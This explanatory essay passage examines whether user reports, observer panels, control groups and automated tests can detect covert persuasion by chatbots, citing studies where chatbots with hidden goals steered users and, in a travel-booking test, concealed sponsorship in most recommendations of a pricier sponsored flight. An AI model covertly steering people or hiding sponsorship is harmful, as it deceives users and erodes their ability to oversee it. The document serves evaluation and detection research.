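The ratings Akbulut and colleagues collected have a similar problem. The table covers the chatbots that had a hidden goal but no instruction to use manipulative tactics. It shows how many of the people who initially leaned the other way switched to the side the chatbot or the cards favoured.

| Subject | Switched after talking to the chatbot | Switched after reading cards | Average rating of the chatbot as balanced (1 to 5) |
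|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 62% | 35% | 3.56 |
| Public policy | 46% | 31% | 3.70 |
| Health supplements | 41% | 46% | 2.48 |

Participants rated the chatbot least balanced on health supplements, where it was no more persuasive than the cards, and fairly balanced on investments, where it had the most influence. Anyone using these ratings to detect covert influence would have examined the health chatbot first.

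One explanation is that people were rating the conversation as a whole. They also found the health chatbot more repetitive, less knowledgeable and less helpful, and someone who is bored and irritated may rate a chatbot low on everything. Another explanation is that people noticed the bias on health supplements and resisted it for that reason. In that case, low ratings would come mostly from failed attempts at persuasion, and people who were persuaded would be content with the chatbot.

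The ratings also changed little when the chatbot became much more manipulative. In the conversations about public policy, 8.8 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers gave it only a goal, and 30.3 per cent did when they told it to manipulate. The average rating for balance fell from 3.70 to 3.50. Individual ratings varied so much that a randomly chosen person whose chatbot was told to manipulate would rate it as less balanced than someone whose chatbot was given only a goal about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the ratings did not differ between the groups.

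People may also report a chatbot because they dislike what it says. In the conspiracy theory experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated the chatbot more highly when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. A chatbot that corrects its users' mistakes could therefore draw more complaints than one that encourages them.

### Asking more people

A single reader misses most covert advertisements, but a group might catch more of them. Suppose ten people judge each item, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of missing an advertisement. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent, so the group's hit rate is about 89 per cent. But ten people also have ten chances to raise a false alarm, so the false alarm rate rises to 18 per cent. Requiring two flags instead of one removes most of those false alarms.

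| Rule for flagging an item | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Chance that a flagged item is an ad | Chance that an unflagged item is an ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person flags it | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8.3% |
| At least one of ten people flags it | 89% | 18% | 35% | 1.4% |
| At least two of ten people flag it | 62% | 1.6% | 81% | 4.1% |

The last two columns assume that one item in ten is an advertisement. When two flags are required, the group does better than a single reader in every column.

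Real groups would do worse, because people tend to miss the same advertisements. A hit rate of 20 per cent might mean that each reader has a one in five chance of recognizing any advertisement, or that everybody recognizes the same fifth of advertisements and nobody recognizes the rest. In the second case, ten readers would find no more than one does. If half of all advertisements were impossible to recognize and each reader recognized 40 per cent of the others, ten readers would find about 50 per cent of the total, well short of 89 per cent. Recognition varied widely among the influencer advertisements in the ASA's tests, with 83 per cent of people recognizing one of them and 30 per cent another.

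Chatbot conversations also pose a practical problem, because normally only one person sees each one. To collect ten judgements of a private conversation, someone has to show it to nine strangers.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a chatbot steers people in general can pool reports from many conversations. In the e-book experiment, about 400 people per version were too few to show that the subtle chatbot drew more reports of bias than the neutral one. If the true rates were 14.6 per cent for the subtle chatbot and 10.7 per cent for the neutral one, a study with about 1,100 people in each group would have a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference, but it would still need the neutral group for comparison.

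### Adding a control group

The false alarm rate is the share of people who report persuasion in a control group that uses the same chatbot without the persuasion. None of these chatbot studies measures that rate cleanly. Every version of the e-book shop promoted something, and Akbulut and colleagues' control group read cards instead of using a chatbot. That group provided a baseline for influence, but not for how many people would call an impartial chatbot biased.

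Once an evaluator has a control group, however, comparing users' choices is often a better way to detect steering than counting their reports of bias. The subtle and neutral e-book chatbots had 403 users each. Most users noticed nothing, and the two groups' reports of bias differed by about 4 points, which chance could explain. Their choices differed by about 14 points, which was highly significant.

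Comparing choices has its own limits. The evaluator has to know, or guess, what the chatbot is promoting. Good arguments can also change choices, and Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it doesn't separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion. The result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. In their study, the comparison cards on health supplements looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the chatbot seemed weak on that subject.

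The company that runs a chatbot can easily make a version without the hidden goal, but an outside regulator may not be able to. The legal rules also depend on the experiment. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the AI Act permits scientific research into how people respond to deceptive AI, but its exclusion for product development before release doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions. A company could study covert persuasion on volunteers in a laboratory, but it couldn't rely on that exclusion to test it on its customers.

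### Observers and sharper questions

Someone reading a transcript has more attention to spare than someone deciding what to buy, and in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments, onlookers were more suspicious than busy shoppers. But attention may not be enough to recognize covert influence. Akbulut and colleagues compared how experts, ordinary people and their AI judge rated a small set of chatbot replies, most of them borderline cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, experts scored 0.15 with the AI judge and −0.046 with the ordinary people.

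Neither score is good, though the replies were deliberately difficult. The AI judge was correct about 95 per cent of the time on clearer examples that experts had labelled. Still, the scores are a reason to doubt that a panel of ordinary readers would reliably find subtle manipulation in a transcript. The experts did not do much better than chance in matching the AI judge either.

Observers also need to know what the chatbot left out. A stranger reading the advice about heat pumps would have no more reason than the homeowner to ask why the third model got only its dimensions and price. Salvi and colleagues therefore gave their AI annotators the catalogue's information on every book. Even so, the two human coders who tested the method agreed least about whether a description was unusually flat, and flat descriptions were among the tactics most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored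 book.

Asking people directly about persuasion makes them look for it, but it raises the rate of false alarms as well as hits. When the ASA asked people to pick out advertisements, 54 per cent said that an influencer's advertisement was definitely one, and 30 per cent said the same of other creators' ordinary posts. If one post in ten is an advertisement, a flag at those rates raises the chance that a post is one from 10 per cent to only 17 per cent, compared with 53 per cent in Amazeen's case. The absence of a flag is slightly more informative than in that case, lowering the chance to 6.8 per cent. The materials were quite different, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that flags can be less useful even when the hit rate is higher.

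A question with a checkable answer works better, such as Salvi and colleagues' request to mark the books the chatbot favoured. Answers to the yes-or-no question alone could not distinguish the subtle chatbot from the neutral one. Detection accuracy, which counts only correctly marked books, clearly distinguished them, at 9.5 per cent for the subtle chatbot and 3.6 per cent for the neutral one. Such a question works only if the evaluator already knows which books the chatbot was promoting.

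### Testing the chatbot without an audience

Researchers can also examine a chatbot's answers without asking anyone whether they noticed persuasion. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated a study by Wu and others in which chatbots acted as booking assistants for a travel site with sponsors. A simulated customer could choose between a sponsored flight to Mumbai for at least $1,200 and another on a similar schedule for at most $700. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average.

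In another test, the customer had already chosen the cheaper airline. The same ten models still mentioned the sponsored flight in 42 per cent of cases, and about 72 per cent of those times they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. The researchers could measure this concealment because they had written the chatbot's instructions, but a real customer could not have detected it.

Maier and colleagues also found that the ten models recommended the sponsored flight only 1.0 per cent of the time when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. The homeowner could use this simple defence by asking for the same facts about all three heat pumps, without having to suspect anything. An evaluator could ask a chatbot for advice with and without first requesting the table and see whether its recommendation changes. However, the study did not instruct the models to resist such requests,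 and a more determined sponsor might also influence what goes into the table.

Automated tests can be as wrong as human reports. In an early version of their work, Maier and colleagues let the AI judge read the models' private reasoning as well as their answers. The reasoning repeated the word "sponsoring" from the instructions, so the judge concluded that the models had disclosed the sponsorship. It put the concealment rate at 3 per cent, whereas the original study had found about 96 per cent. The researchers caught the mistake only because they had a published figure for comparison.

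Testing a chatbot's outputs can show which manipulative tactics it uses and how often, but not whether they influence people. The most recognizable tactics may not be the most effective. In Akbulut and colleagues' exploratory analysis, conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while conversations that disparaged other people or groups were more likely to.

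### What reports are good for

Once a company has built a button for reporting suspected persuasion, it can easily collect reports from every user, whereas an experiment with a control group covers a few thousand people and a few products. These reports can be useful leads. In the e-book experiment, four fifths of the books that people marked after using the forceful chatbot were sponsored. An investigator who knew nothing about the sponsorship could have counted which books users marked and checked those first.

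Users can also notice things that nobody thought to test. The AI judge in Google DeepMind's evaluation checked for eight tactics researchers had chosen in advance, which did not include leaving a good product out of a recommendation. Most users would miss such an omission too, but if thousands of people ask about heat pumps, some will own the omitted model and wonder why the chatbot says so little about it. An investigator could learn what to measure from one detailed complaint, even though it wouldn't show how many other people the chatbot steered.

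The company should not read much into a lack of reports, because people who notice persuasion may not bother to press a button. Suppose only one in 50 of those who would answer yes in a survey presses it. The hit rate falls from 20 to 0.4 per cent and the false alarm rate from 2 to 0.04 per cent. The ratio between the rates is still 10, so each report is as informative as before, but the absence of a report tells the company almost nothing. If one conversation in ten contained covert persuasion, not receiving a report about a particular conversation would lower the chance that it contained any from 10 to 9.97 per cent. The calculation also assumes that everyone reports in good faith, and a manufacturer's competitors might not.

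### Whether advertising is a fair guide to AI

The rates of 20 and 2 per cent come from articles about banking and ice cream, and the e-books were cheap, so people had little to lose by overlooking the persuasion. A person asking a chatbot about her pension or her vote might be more careful, which could raise the hit rate. Her caution could also raise the false alarm rate, as other kinds of vigilance seem to.

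There are also reasons to expect fewer people to recognize covert persuasion by a chatbot. Unlike a printed advertisement, a chatbot can change its approach when a user seems doubtful. Readers have had years to learn what sponsored articles look like but have much less experience with paid advice from AI. Akbulut and colleagues tested more serious subjects than e-books, and their participants still rated the chatbots with hidden goals as fairly balanced on policy and investments. But the stakes in that study were small bonuses and invented products, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether the chatbot had a hidden goal.

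Rates from one population may not apply to another. In 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US, Akbulut and colleagues found a significant difference in how people's beliefs or actions changed. The researchers did not test whether people in these countries differ in noticing persuasion, but it would be unwise to assume that they don't. An evaluator would have to measure both rates again for each country, subject and kind of chatbot.

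People would have to be much better at noticing AI persuasion before their not reporting it was reassuring. With a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, they would need a hit rate of about 54 per cent for the absence of a report to halve the chance of covert persuasion from 10 to 5 per cent. In the e-book experiment, only 40 per cent of people reported bias even when the researchers had warned them that the chatbot would promote certain books.
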